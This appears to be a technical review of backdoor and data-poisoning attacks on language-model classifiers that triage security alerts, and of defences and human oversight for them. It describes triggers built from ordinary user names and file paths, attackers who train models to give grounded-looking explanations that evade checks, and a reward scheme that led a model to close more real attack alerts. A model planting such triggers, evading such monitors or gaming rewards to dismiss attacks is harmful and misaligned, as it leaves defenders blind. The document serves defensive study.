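For token t, pₜ is the model's predicted probabilities, yₜ is the correct token and hₜ is the model's internal state. Each token's term adds at most one direction to the sum. Training usually corrects the model only on its answer, so a single-token answer gives a sum with one term, and the whole change lies in one direction. H is then 0 for every example, clean or poisoned. A label of two or three tokens, or an output layer with only two possible labels, would leave little more to measure.

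GradSentry's perfect scores may partly reflect answer length, though this is an inference from the formula. Most questions in these datasets have short answers, and the poisoning added a long phrase to them. A longer answer has more terms in the sum, so it can spread over more directions. An experiment with poisoned answers as short as the clean ones would show whether length contributed to the scores, and would also be much closer to alert triage.

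### SCOUT: which words drive the label

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, tested their method on classifiers, which makes it more directly relevant here. The defender first trains a small temporary classifier on the suspect data. For each training example with the label that an attacker would want, the defender removes one word at a time and measures how much the classifier's score for that label falls:

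S(w, x) = f(x) − f(x without w)

The defender averages this over all the examples that contain the word. A trigger should have a large average, because the classifier has learned to rely on it. The defender then removes every example that has the attacker's label and contains one of the words with the largest averages, discards the temporary classifier, and trains the real one on the remaining examples. The procedure adds 19–32% to training time.

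For a triage model, the label to check is "harmless", so the SOC would not have to guess what the attacker wants.

The researchers fine-tuned small language models such as DistilBERT and MobileBERT, with poisoning rates of 5–10%. They used familiar attacks on datasets of film reviews and news articles, including one that used meaningless rare words as triggers. They also built attacks with triggers that fit naturally into the text. In one, the name of a fictional social media app made a mental health classifier fail to detect social media addiction. In another, a common symptom pushed a diagnosis towards high blood pressure.

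The paper compares SCOUT with four earlier defences. ONION removes words that make a text less predictable. STRIP is the input-mixing test from the Android experiments. MDP hides words and measures how the model's internal representation changes. BTU looks for abnormal changes in the parameters that represent individual words. The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of trigger, averaged over six combinations of dataset and model.

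| Defence | Meaningless rare words as triggers | Ordinary subject vocabulary as triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92% |
| ONION | 15% | 67% |
| STRIP | 19% | 74% |
| MDP | 19% | 43% |
| BTU | 19% | 52% |
| SCOUT | 12% | 30% |

The two columns come from different datasets and partly different models, so the comparison is rough. Even so, all the earlier defences did much worse when the trigger was a word that fit naturally in the text. ONION and STRIP mostly failed, while MDP and BTU still stopped about half of the attacks.

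SCOUT had the best averages, but 30% is still a high success rate for an attack. Some of that may be ordinary error, since the paper does not report how often an unpoisoned classifier makes the same mistakes. SCOUT was weaker against writing-style triggers, with 42–67% of attacks still succeeding. At least one accuracy figure is also hard to believe. The paper reports that a diagnosis classifier improved from 79% to 94% after filtering, a much larger gain than for any other defence or model in the table. Afane and colleagues left adaptive attackers to future work.

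### User names and file paths in alerts

A filter that looks for unpredictable words, such as ONION, would flag a large part of every alert, because alerts are full of host names, file paths and long identifiers that would look odd in ordinary prose. Removing those words would also remove evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that ONION lowered accuracy on one of the question-answering datasets from about 75% to 57–59%, and an alert without its file path may be harder to judge than a question without one of its words.

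The other problem is that a trigger can be an ordinary part of an alert. Karlsen and Eilertsen's trigger was a user's name, and the more effective trigger in the agent experiments was a family of file paths. Neither would stand out among thousands of similar names and paths. A filter strict enough to catch them would also reject most normal alerts.

SCOUT avoids this problem because it measures a word's effect on the label rather than how unusual the word is. But some words have a strong effect for good reasons. For example, the name of a company's backup software may be excellent evidence that an alert is harmless. SCOUT flags a fixed percentage of words, those with the strongest effect, so it will flag some even in clean data. If it removed the harmless alerts that mention the backup software, a classifier trained on the remaining alerts might raise a false alarm every night when the backup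 ran. The paper gives no results for unpoisoned data.

A SOC could instead have an analyst read the list of flagged words before removing anything. The list would be far shorter than the training data, and an analyst would probably recognise the backup software. An unfamiliar user name near the top would be worth investigating. Even if it turned out to be an accidental association, like the one in Cylance's antivirus product, the SOC would want to correct it.

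### Disabling a backdoor without the trigger

Some researchers have tried to disable backdoors without identifying the trigger. Much of this work concerns LoRA adapters. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged. This takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, and people can share the adapter separately from the model.

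*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (roughly, "Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, November 2026) describes three methods that disable a backdoor before anyone triggers it. The first finds and removes the directions in an adapter through which the trigger acts. This lowered attack success from almost 100% to under 10%. The second adds separate blocks to the model during fine-tuning, steers the harmful behaviour into one of them, and switches that block off before use. In most tests, this reduced attack success from 100% to 0–10%. The third plants several known backdoors in copies of a suspect model, finds and suppresses the components that all of them affect, and then briefly retrains the model on ordinary tasks.

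In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues found that when they added known backdoors to a compromised model, an unknown backdoor already there gathered with them in the model's internal representations. Retraining the model to respond normally to the known triggers could then also affect the unknown backdoor.

Removing a direction from an adapter takes little data. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes a version in which the defender runs 12 harmless instructions with and without each of six added phrases, which gives 72 differences for each part of the adapter. The phrases can be known triggers, guesses at triggers, or just polite remarks. The defender then finds the direction in which the differences vary most and subtracts it from the adapter's weights.

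The main caveat, as the paper's title indicates, is that suppressing a backdoor is not the same as erasing it. By default, the procedure removes only one direction from each part of the adapter, so some of the backdoor could remain and later training might revive it. A low attack success rate straight after treatment would therefore not prove that the backdoor is gone. This matters for a triage model because its operators have reason to retrain it often. The procedure might also remove something useful from a clean adapter.

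Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, correct an adapter by realigning its directions with those of the trusted original model. They report that this worked against five attacks on three models with little loss of normal performance, and that computing the correction took under 20 seconds. The method requires an original model the defender can trust, so it does not help if the backdoor is in that model.

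Luong and Chen, in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that fine-tuning on clean data with LoRA is notably bad at removing backdoors. The changes LoRA makes are too weak compared with the original weights, and they point in the wrong directions. A SOC that chooses LoRA to save money when fine-tuning on its own clean alerts may therefore adapt the model well to those alerts but leave an inherited backdoor in place.

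In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs. A direction derived from general questions worked no better than random directions. One derived from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knew the trigger could search for it instead.

### Weights, data or only outputs

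None of the tests described here used security alerts. The table lists what each method would require from a SOC and some other gaps in the evidence.

| Method | What the defender must hold | What it detects or changes | What was not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for open-weight models | The weights of a model that can write text | A string that activates the backdoor | One-word labels |
| Scan of the weights alone | The weights | One token of the trigger | Large models |
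| GradSentry | The fine-tuning data and the weights of the model to be tuned | Poisoned training examples | Examples in which only the label is wrong |
| SCOUT | The labelled training data | Words with an unusually strong effect on a label | Large classifiers and data without poison |
| Removing directions from an adapter | The adapter and its base model | Reduces the trigger's effect | One-word triage labels |

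A SOC that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own old alerts could use most of these methods. A SOC that downloads a finished classifier has the weights but not the training data, so it can't use GradSentry or SCOUT. One that pays for a triage service may have neither the weights nor the training data.

A defender who sees only a model's outputs has few published options. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt, on the theory that a poisoned model will copy them more readily than a clean one. The defender has to know the unwanted behaviour, and a SOC does. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried ICLScan on 36 of their models, it detected 13, while their own scanner detected 31.

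The name-swapping test that would have clarified Karlsen and Eilertsen's results also requires only the model's outputs. An organisation with 5,000 user accounts could put each account name into 20 known malicious alerts and check whether the label changes. That would take 100,000 queries, about as many as the alerts a large SOC receives in a few days. The test could expose a backdoor triggered by one of those names, but not one triggered by a string outside the list.

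## Checking a classifier's label against its explanation

A SOC that sees only its model's outputs could examine each verdict as it arrives instead of testing a list of possible triggers. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) propose asking the classifier for a one-sentence reason with each label, then measuring how much of the reason comes from the text being classified. The defender needs 256 clean examples, but not the weights, the training data or knowledge of which label the attacker wants.

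### Groundedness Drift

Liu and Zou call their score Groundedness Drift:

D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

G₁ is the share of the reason's content words that also occur in the input. The count excludes common words such as "the" and a short list of words that could appear in any explanation. G₂ is the similarity between the reason and the closest-matching clause of the input, using a standard measure that gives rare words more weight. D is close to 0 when the reason repeats the input's own words and close to 1 when the two have almost nothing in common.

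Suppose an alert reads "Backup program copied 400 files from the accounts server to the storage server overnight". The model labels it harmless and gives the reason "The nightly backup copied files to the storage server". Five of the six content words in the reason occur in the alert, so G₁ is 0.83. G₂ is about 0.7 if every word has equal weight, so D is 1 − 0.83, or 0.17. The sixth word, "nightly", means nearly the same as "overnight", but G₁ counts only exact matches. Recognising paraphrases would require a second model, which Liu and Zou wanted to avoid.

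If the model had written "Normal maintenance by an authorised employee", the reason would share no words with the alert and D would be 1.

To set the cut-off, the defender runs the 256 clean examples through the model, groups them by the model's label, and finds the score in each group that only 5% of its examples exceed. If the model labelled 200 of them harmless and 10 of those scored above 0.6, the cut-off for "harmless" would be 0.6. The check would accept the first reason about the backup and send the second to a reviewer, even though the alert is harmless in both cases.

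Separate cut-offs make sense because a normal reason may look different for each label. A malicious alert usually contains something the model can cite, but a harmless one may contain nothing of note, so the reason is more likely to describe what is missing and may share fewer words with the alert. With a single cut-off, the check could reject too many "harmless" verdicts and hardly any "malicious" ones.

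If 1% of a SOC's alerts are malicious, a random sample of 256 would include only two or three malicious alerts, too few to set a cut-off for the malicious label. This matters little for triage, because analysts read the alerts labelled malicious anyway, so the SOC needs to check only the others.

### Reviews, questions and news

Liu and Zou planted backdoors in two language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights, at a poisoning rate of 10%. They used five public datasets: two of film reviews and one each of questions, online comments and news articles. The four families of attack used a rare word, an inserted sentence, a pair of rare words, or a sentence written to fit its surroundings. They trained three models for each of the 40 combinations of language model, dataset and attack.

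Without the check, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time. With it, at most 1.9% got through in 37 of the 40 combinations. The three exceptions were all Qwen models that sorted news articles, where 5.6%, 9.8% and 50.3% got through, the last with the sentence written to fit in. The same attack on Mistral got through only 1.0% of the time, so Liu and Zou attribute the failure to the way Qwen generates explanations. To know in advance whether the check would work on its own model, a SOC would have to plant a backdoor in a copy and test the check on that.

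The check was allowed a false positive rate of up to 5% and rejected at most 3.7% of clean examples. The 3.7% figure may be slightly too low. The main text describes cut-offs based on the 256 separate examples, but an appendix indicates that the cut-offs in the main comparison came from the clean test examples themselves. In a smaller experiment that used the separate examples, Liu and Zou averaged the scores of five randomly sampled reasons for each input, and the false positive rate reached 7.0% in one setting.

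None of the datasets contains security data. The closest is the set of online comments, which the model classifies as toxic or not, but the backdoor there made it label comments toxic, which would be a false alarm in a SOC. To hide an attack, a backdoor has to make the model label a malicious alert harmless. The check may be weaker against that error if reasons for "harmless" do tend to share fewer words with the input. Alerts also have so much standard wording in common that a model could produce a seemingly grounded reason just by mentioning a user, a process and a host.

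### ONION and other checks on single inputs

ONION, which did poorly against ordinary vocabulary in the SCOUT experiments, is the best-known earlier check on single inputs. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the observation that a meaningless word in the middle of a sentence makes the sentence less predictable. They use a small language model, GPT-2, to compute the text's perplexity p₀, then remove each word in turn and compute the perplexity pᵢ of what remains:

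fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A high fᵢ means that the word made the text less probable. ONION deletes every word whose fᵢ is above a cut-off and passes the rest to the classifier. On two older kinds of model, this lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. It was generally less effective when the trigger was a whole sentence, whose words make each other more predictable.

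Liu and Zou compared their method with ONION, BBCaL and Chain-of-Scrutiny. BBCaL alters the input step by step and checks whether the label stays the same. Chain-of-Scrutiny has the model reason through the question and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. The table gives the share of attacks that got through on Qwen, averaged over the five datasets, with a false positive limit of 5%.

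| Trigger | Groundedness Drift | ONION | BBCaL | Chain-of-Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 2% | 44% | 100% | 85% |
| Inserted sentence | 1% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Pair of rare words | 1% | 61% | 100% | 82% |
| Sentence written to fit in | 11% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

ONION does much worse here than in its original paper, partly because the task is different. In one of the original tests, ONION removed at least one word from 29% of clean texts. That does little harm if the classifier still gets the right answer from the remaining words. But a check that sends every altered text to a reviewer would have a false positive rate of 29%, and reducing that rate to 5% means raising the cut-off and missing more triggers.

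*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) also reports that ONION's performance depends heavily on the kind of trigger. Its AUC was 0.79 for a rare word and between 0.23 and 0.65 for three less conspicuous triggers, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The other two competing methods were tested outside the conditions they were designed for. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *BBCaL*, developed their method for images, where adding a little noise is easy, and reported an average AUC above 0.84. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, tested backdoors planted through the prompt, mostly in larger models, and usually caught over 80% of them. They doubted that small models could reason well enough for the method to work. The table is therefore good evidence that Groundedness Drift suits small poisoned classifiers, but weaker evidence against the ideas behind the other methods.

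Li and colleagues also suggest that ONION mistakes specialist terms for triggers. It would probably make the same mistake with the host names and file paths in alerts. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes replacing GPT-2 with a language model trained on code as a partial remedy for source code. A SOC could similarly use a model trained on logs, though this would not help against a trigger that is an ordinary user name.

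### Does the reason have to be true?

A model's stated reason for a label may not be what determined it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such explanations "questionably faithful". They argue that a model generates its explanation the way it generates any other text, without access to how it made the prediction. Asking for an explanation may also change the prediction, and models can produce coherent justifications for wrong answers. Liu and Zou's prompt has the model give the label before the reason, so the wording of the reason can't affect the label, but the reason then justifies a label the model has already chosen.

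Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a model's explanation can help predict its judgement on a similar case. They gave 18 models short case descriptions, mostly of people such as patients or employees, and asked for a two-way judgement and an explanation. Other models then predicted the original model's judgement on a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11–37% of the prediction errors, but 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. The researchers tested ordinary models, and a planted backdoor could make explanations less reliable.

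Groundedness Drift can work even if the reasons are false, as long as they look different when a trigger has determined the label. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) found such a difference when they asked backdoored models to explain their verdicts on film reviews. GPT-4o graded the explanations from 1 to 5, and the average grade for relevance was 2.0 with a one-word trigger, compared with 4.5 for clean reviews. While explaining a triggered verdict, the model also gave less attention to the review and more to the words it had just written, which would help explain why so few of the review's words appear in the reason.

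In about 17% of triggered cases, the explanation named the trigger as the cause. An analyst who read that an alert was harmless because of one odd word would probably investigate. But naming that word would improve the explanation's Groundedness Drift score, because the word occurs in the input.

Liu and Zou's figures suggest that the check misses most ordinary mistakes. On the online comments, the poisoned Qwen models mislabelled about 15% of clean examples, but the check rejected at most 3.7% of the clean examples. Even if every rejected example was a mistake, the check caught only about a quarter of the mistakes. This suggests that the reasons aren't poor simply because the labels are wrong, since the check would then catch ordinary mistakes too. A SOC should therefore not expect it to find most of the attacks that an untampered model misses.

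### Attackers who also shape the explanation

In the main tests, the attacker tampered only with labels. Liu and Zou also tested an attacker who knows about the check and trains the model to give explanations that look grounded for its false labels. They developed a second check for this case, Unsupported Groundedness, which examines inputs that the first check has accepted.

1. Ask the model for a label again, with up to two exact quotations from the input as evidence.
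2. Ask it to classify the quotations alone, and then the input without them.
3. Ask it to classify up to five parts of the input separately, such as the headline and opening sentence of an article.

An input is suspicious if the quotations alone get a different label, if removing them leaves the label unchanged, or if the labels for the parts differ from the label for the whole. The defender again sets the cut-offs from clean examples. The table shows the range across the four attack families for Qwen on news articles.

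| False positive budget | Attacks that got through Groundedness Drift | Attacks that got through both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69–92% | 46–63% |
| 20% | 46–86% | 43–51% |

The second check helps, but more than 40% of attacks still got through, even at a false positive rate that few SOCs could tolerate. Liu and Zou consider that rate too high for automatic blocking.

The second check relies on the compromised model to judge its own evidence, and a quotation may contain the trigger. An explanation can also be grounded in the input and support the label without having caused it, and Liu and Zou leave detecting such explanations as an open problem. The check may work less well on alerts than on news articles, because a single sentence of an article often reveals its topic, while a file path or user name alone may not indicate whether an alert is malicious. It also requires up to 12 model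 calls per input, with an average of about nine for clean articles.

### Models that return only a label

A silent classifier often has no explanation to check. Karlsen and Eilertsen's models, for example, could only choose between two labels, and Liu and Zou exclude such models from their method. A SOC whose model can write text may still ask only for a label, since a label is quicker and cheaper to produce than an explanation nobody plans to read.

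Leaving out the explanation to save resources rules out Groundedness Drift, and the remaining checks are less convincing. ONION still works because it examines only the input. *RAP* also checks single inputs, by adding a word that lowers the model's confidence on clean text but has much less effect when a trigger is present. According to *ConfGuard* (2025), RAP needs the model's full output scores, which an outside service may not provide.

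A defender can also delete words from each new input one at a time, as SCOUT does with training examples, and check whether the answer changes. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes this as better suited to classifiers than to chatbots, where deleting a sensitive word can change the answer for good reason. The method needs only labels, but a 50-word alert would take 50 extra calls, so 10,000 such alerts a day would take 500,000. Like SCOUT, it would also tend to flag legitimate evidence.

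Wen and colleagues' own method, SpecGuard, adds almost no overhead on systems that already use a small "draft" model to speed up a large one. The draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model is clean, it will not predict what a trigger makes the large model write, so the large model will reject more of its proposals. Using these rejections to detect four kinds of backdoor gave AUCs of 0.93–0.97. But a one-token label gives the large model only one proposal to accept or reject, so the method would amount to checking whether a small clean model agrees with the large one. Small models would probably disagree on many difficult alerts.

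SpecGuard may also be less robust than Wen and colleagues suggest. In one of their tests, an attacker who knew the draft model succeeded 92% of the time while the AUC fell to 0.56, barely better than guessing. This result appears to conflict with their conclusion that no attacker in their experiments combined a high success rate with low detectability.

A SOC that wants to use Groundedness Drift can change its prompt to ask for a reason, if the model can write one. It would then have to remeasure the model's accuracy, because Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking for an explanation can make predictions worse.

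### Five hundred harmless alerts a day

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. A false positive rate of 5% would send about 500 harmless alerts a day to review. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 25 hours, or a full day's work for about three analysts. At the 7.0% rate from the smaller experiment, about 700 harmless alerts a day would need review.

If five of the day's alerts contained a trigger and the check caught all five, about 1% of the alerts in the review queue would be real attacks, up from 5 in 10,000 among all alerts. Reviewers would still find nothing in the other 99%. On most days no alerts would contain a trigger, and the queue would hold only false positives and perhaps a few of the model's ordinary mistakes.

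A stricter cut-off would shorten the queue, but 256 clean examples limit how strict it can be. If the SOC used the highest score among them as its cut-off, a new clean alert would exceed it about once in 257 times, or roughly 39 false positives a day. Reducing that to ten a day would require about a thousand clean examples. Liu and Zou do not report how many attacks would get through at such low false positive rates. Their AUC was above 0.99 for every attack on the film reviews and questions, so the check might still catch most attacks there. For the worst case on news articles, the AUC was only 0.75.

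## Human review of automated alert triage

A SOC's triage setup determines whether anyone would read 500 extra alerts a day. Several large security vendors now sell language-model agents that classify alerts, and their documentation describes which alerts the agents can close without a person's approval.

### What deployed agents can close

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent comes closest to classifying alerts without human review. According to Microsoft's documentation, it starts automatically whenever a supported alert appears. It resolves alerts that it classifies as false positives, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as malicious.

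The agent originally handled emails that employees reported as phishing. A preview version also covers some cloud and identity alerts, including possible log tampering and attempts to disable security tools. Microsoft reports that one hospital network saves nearly 200 hours a month because the agent handles thousands of false phishing alerts.

The agent records an explanation for every verdict and the steps that led to it. Analysts can check any closed alert, but they aren't required to. The agent's performance page shows daily activity, average time per alert and computing use, none of which would reveal that the agent had started to dismiss one kind of attack.

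Analysts can correct the agent only on email alerts. The agent learns from a changed verdict only if the analyst also selects an option to use the correction for teaching. It then turns the analyst's comment into a written lesson, which the analyst can preview and an administrator can later reject. This is safer than retraining on every undisputed verdict, but analysts can correct only the closures they read.

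Google's Triage Agent gives a verdict, a confidence level and an explanation. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* says investigations start automatically by default once an organisation has opted in. According to Google, the agent processed more than 5 million alerts in a year (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The customer decides what happens after the verdict by building a playbook, an automated series of steps. Google's *Agentic Automation* gives an example that closes false positives automatically if the agent's confidence is high and sends the rest to an analyst. Google's *Triage and respond to cases* describes a playbook that waits for an analyst to choose between escalating and closing. The amount of human review can therefore differ between SOCs that use the same agent.

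Requiring a model to have high confidence before it dismisses an alert without human review is a sensible guard against ordinary mistakes, but it may not help against a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that triggers made poisoned models' output more predictable, so a triage model might be especially confident about the alerts it was poisoned to dismiss.

CrowdStrike says its Charlotte AI also lets customers set their own criteria for escalating, closing or routing alerts. The company trained it on millions of past triage decisions and reports more than 98% agreement with its own analysts (CrowdStrike, 2025). Google also evaluates its agent by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts.

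Agreement with experts is a reasonable measure, but it can't reveal attacks that both the experts and the model miss. Like accuracy, it can also be high when the model misses a large share of real attacks, if nearly all alerts are harmless. CrowdStrike's announcement does not give a separate figure for real attacks.

### A 98% target that fell to 90.8%

In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, CrowdStrike researchers Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system in more detail. They trained a model on 388,336 Windows alerts that analysts had labelled. The analysts said they would be comfortable with closing alerts automatically if at least 98% of the closed alerts were harmless (98% precision).

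The researchers chose a cut-off that met the 98% precision target on two weeks of data. In the following week, precision fell to 90.8%, so about 9 of every 100 closed alerts were malicious instead of 2. CrowdStrike's customer summary, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, reports that the system could close 64.8% of harmless alerts in that week's data, but labels this result as 98% precision and does not mention the fall.

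A precision target also means little unless the share of malicious alerts is known. The paper's scores for other models imply that about 60% of the alerts in one test sample were malicious, far more than most SOCs see. In a batch of 10,000 alerts with 100 malicious ones, closing every alert would be 99% precise and meet the analysts' target. A SOC with mostly harmless alerts should therefore set a limit on the share of malicious alerts that the model closes.

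### How often models dismiss real attacks

Other studies report very different figures for that share. In one test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified 96%. Claude caught all 50 attacks in that test but only four of five in a second dataset, and five attacks are too few to say much about its miss rate.

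*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports much worse results for five common agent designs. They investigated 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks, and missed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an unsuccessful search as evidence that nothing was wrong. When their searches found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts.

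In the paper's own design, separate agents propose a verdict, challenge it and judge the dispute. This design missed only 3.1% of attack alerts while escalating 18.4% of all alerts. The result is less impressive than it sounds because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. A program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms.

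In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network. Earlier stages of the detection system had found 39 attacks, and a language model then decided which alerts to close. Without any poisoning, the two Google models tested removed about 90% of the false alarms, but one also closed every alert for 12 of the attacks (31%) and the other did so for 17 (44%).

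Training can make this worse. Canale trained a small model with rewards for its verdicts:

| Model's decision | Harmless alert | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
| Send to review | 0 | +0.5 |

If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, closing it gives an average reward of 1 − 2p and sending it to review gives 0.5p. Closing gives the higher reward whenever p is below 0.4, so a model that maximised its reward would close an alert to which it assigned a 39% chance of being an attack.

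Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not been trained on. Afterwards, it wrongly closed 43–86% of them across six runs. Canale considers the reward a plausible explanation for the increase but could not test this directly. A SOC could create a serious blind spot this way even if all its training data were clean.

### Test sets and seeded attacks

A SOC can measure its model's miss rate by adding known attacks to the alert stream and counting how many the model fails to escalate. This partly solves the missing-label problem, because the SOC knows the right answer for every seeded alert. If the model's true recall is 90%, chance would typically shift the result of a 200-attack test by only about two percentage points. The test would quickly expose a model that dismissed every alert, as Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned models may have done.

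Tests with seeded attacks are less informative about attacks unlike them. Canale's full detection system found 88% of simulated attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of simulated attacks of other types.

Seeded attacks are even worse at finding a backdoor because, like Gmail's fixed test set, they would contain an unknown trigger only by chance. If the trigger is one of an organisation's 5,000 user names, and the SOC gives each of its 200 seeded attacks a random user name, the chance that the trigger appears at all is about 4%. Even if it did appear, it would probably add only one miss to about 20 ordinary ones.

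### Random review of dismissed alerts

Reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts does not require anyone to guess the trigger. If the model has wrongly dismissed k alerts because of a backdoor, and analysts review each dismissed alert with probability s, the chance that they see at least one of the k alerts is

1 − (1 − s)^k

The table gives this chance for several review rates.

| Alerts hidden by the backdoor | 1% reviewed | 5% reviewed | 10% reviewed |
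|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Random review of dismissed alerts works well against a backdoor that hides many alerts but poorly against one used for a single quiet intrusion. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hidden alert, analysts would have to review about 14% of dismissed alerts if the backdoor hid 20 alerts, and about 45% if it hid five.

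The workload depends on how long each review takes, and estimates vary widely. CrowdStrike assumed 5 minutes per alert in its 2025 announcement, Google gives 30 minutes for a typical manual analysis, and Khanna and colleagues estimate about an hour. If a SOC dismisses 10,000 alerts a day, reviewing 5% of them each day would take about 42, 250 or 500 hours. Only the lowest of these seems realistic for most teams.

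The reviewer also has to recognise the attack. At a 5% review rate, the chance of catching at least one of 20 hidden alerts is 64% if reviewers recognise every one they see, but 40% if they recognise only half. A reviewer who reads the model's explanation first may be more inclined to agree with it, so it would be sensible to hide the model's verdict and explanation until the reviewer has made their own decision.

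A SOC can improve its chances of finding a hidden alert by focusing its reviews on alerts where a wrong dismissal would do the most harm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 dismissed alerts concern important servers, and all 20 hidden alerts are among them. Reviewing 100 alerts chosen at random from all 10,000 gives an 18% chance of seeing a hidden one, while reviewing 100 chosen at random from those 500 gives about a 99% chance. But if the hidden alerts are all outside the 500, reviewing only that group will miss them, so some reviews should still be drawn at random from all dismissed alerts.

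If reviewers found an attack that the model had wrongly dismissed, the SOC could investigate it, for instance by changing the user name or file path and checking whether the label changes. The wrong dismissal alone would not prove that the model had a backdoor.

### A second model

Checking each dismissal with a second model is cheaper than human review. If the second model catches 80% of attacks and the trigger doesn't affect it, it should catch roughly 80% of those the first model was trained to dismiss.

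Using a second model to check the first assumes that the second does not have the same backdoor. Both could have it if they were fine-tuned from the same poisoned base model or trained on the same mislabelled alerts. Using a different type of model may not prevent this, since triggers that Severi and colleagues designed using a neural network also worked on a classifier built from decision trees.

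In the CrowdStrike research system, Khanna and colleagues use a second model to estimate whether the first model's verdict is correct. They fine-tuned both from the same base model and used labels from the same training set. This is a reasonable way to estimate confidence, but if someone had poisoned those labels, the second model would have learned to rate the same wrong verdicts as correct.

Asking a model to check its own work is weaker still. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, one design that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 errors but introduced 79 new ones. Another corrected 25 and introduced 132. A separate judge corrected 31 errors and introduced none. But all these designs used the same underlying model, so the experiments do not show whether a separate judge would help if that model had a backdoor.

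A simple classifier trained only on analyst-confirmed labels might be a better second check, since a support vector machine outperformed the language models that Rieger and colleagues tested. The classifier would still raise false alarms. If it flagged 2% of the alerts that the language model dismissed, a SOC that dismissed 10,000 alerts a day would have 200 more to review.

### Rules the model cannot override

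A fixed rule can send certain alerts to an analyst regardless of how the model classifies them. Unlike the other checks, this rule protects those alerts even if nobody discovers the backdoor.

Canale tested such a rule in the simulation. Software without a language model combines several signals into a risk score between 0 and 1. Alerts that score 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do certain rare and severe signals. The language model may close any other alert only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9.

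The system detected 127 attacks over three simulated two-day periods. Of these, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's output, so a model that dismissed everything could have hidden at most 25, or 20%. Google's Gemini 4 hid none of the 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, it hid four attacks.

The confidence limit was less dependable than the risk limit. One small model reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence limit never stopped it, and it hid 15 of the 25 attacks. The risk limit still protected the other 102.

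Overlapping alerts also helped. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but in the first three periods each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. A backdoor might fail for the same reason if its trigger appeared in only some of an intrusion's alerts. A trigger such as the intruder's user name would probably appear in more of them.

The 20% ceiling is an average over simulated attacks, and someone who planted a backdoor could aim it at attacks that the rules don't cover. The simulation also assumes unusually complete logs. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detection systems found the test intruders only once within a realistic limit on false alarms. Fixed rules limit what the model can hide, but they don't help with attacks that the earlier stages never detect.

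Commercial products already allow rules of this kind. Microsoft's customers can switch individual alert types on or off for the agent, so a SOC could keep alerts about disabled security tools away from it. Google's customers can add conditions to their playbooks. Each protected alert type adds work for analysts, who must also review its false alarms.

### Official guidance

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is mostly about protecting data. It recommends that organisations record where their data came from and who changed it, verify files with cryptographic hashes, and sign datasets digitally. It also recommends protecting user feedback in the same way as other training data, which would cover analysts' corrections to a triage model.

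These records would make some kinds of tampering harder and help investigators afterwards. A SOC that recorded who or what assigned each label could keep a model's own verdicts out of its training data. But a signature shows only that a file has not changed since someone signed it, so it would still be valid if the dataset already contained poisoned examples at that point.

The guidance asks for signed datasets but not signed models, although it tells organisations to verify that the models they use are legitimate. A signature on a model's weights could expose an edit made after signing, but not a backdoor the supplier planted beforehand. The guidance also recommends that suppliers certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but this only helps if the supplier has found the problem.

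Some of its other advice is poorly suited to backdoors. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that even a hundred times as much data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. It also says that gradual changes in a model's performance are probably natural and that abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. But a backdoor may cause no measurable change, and the attack on the Abilene network's detector was deliberately gradual.

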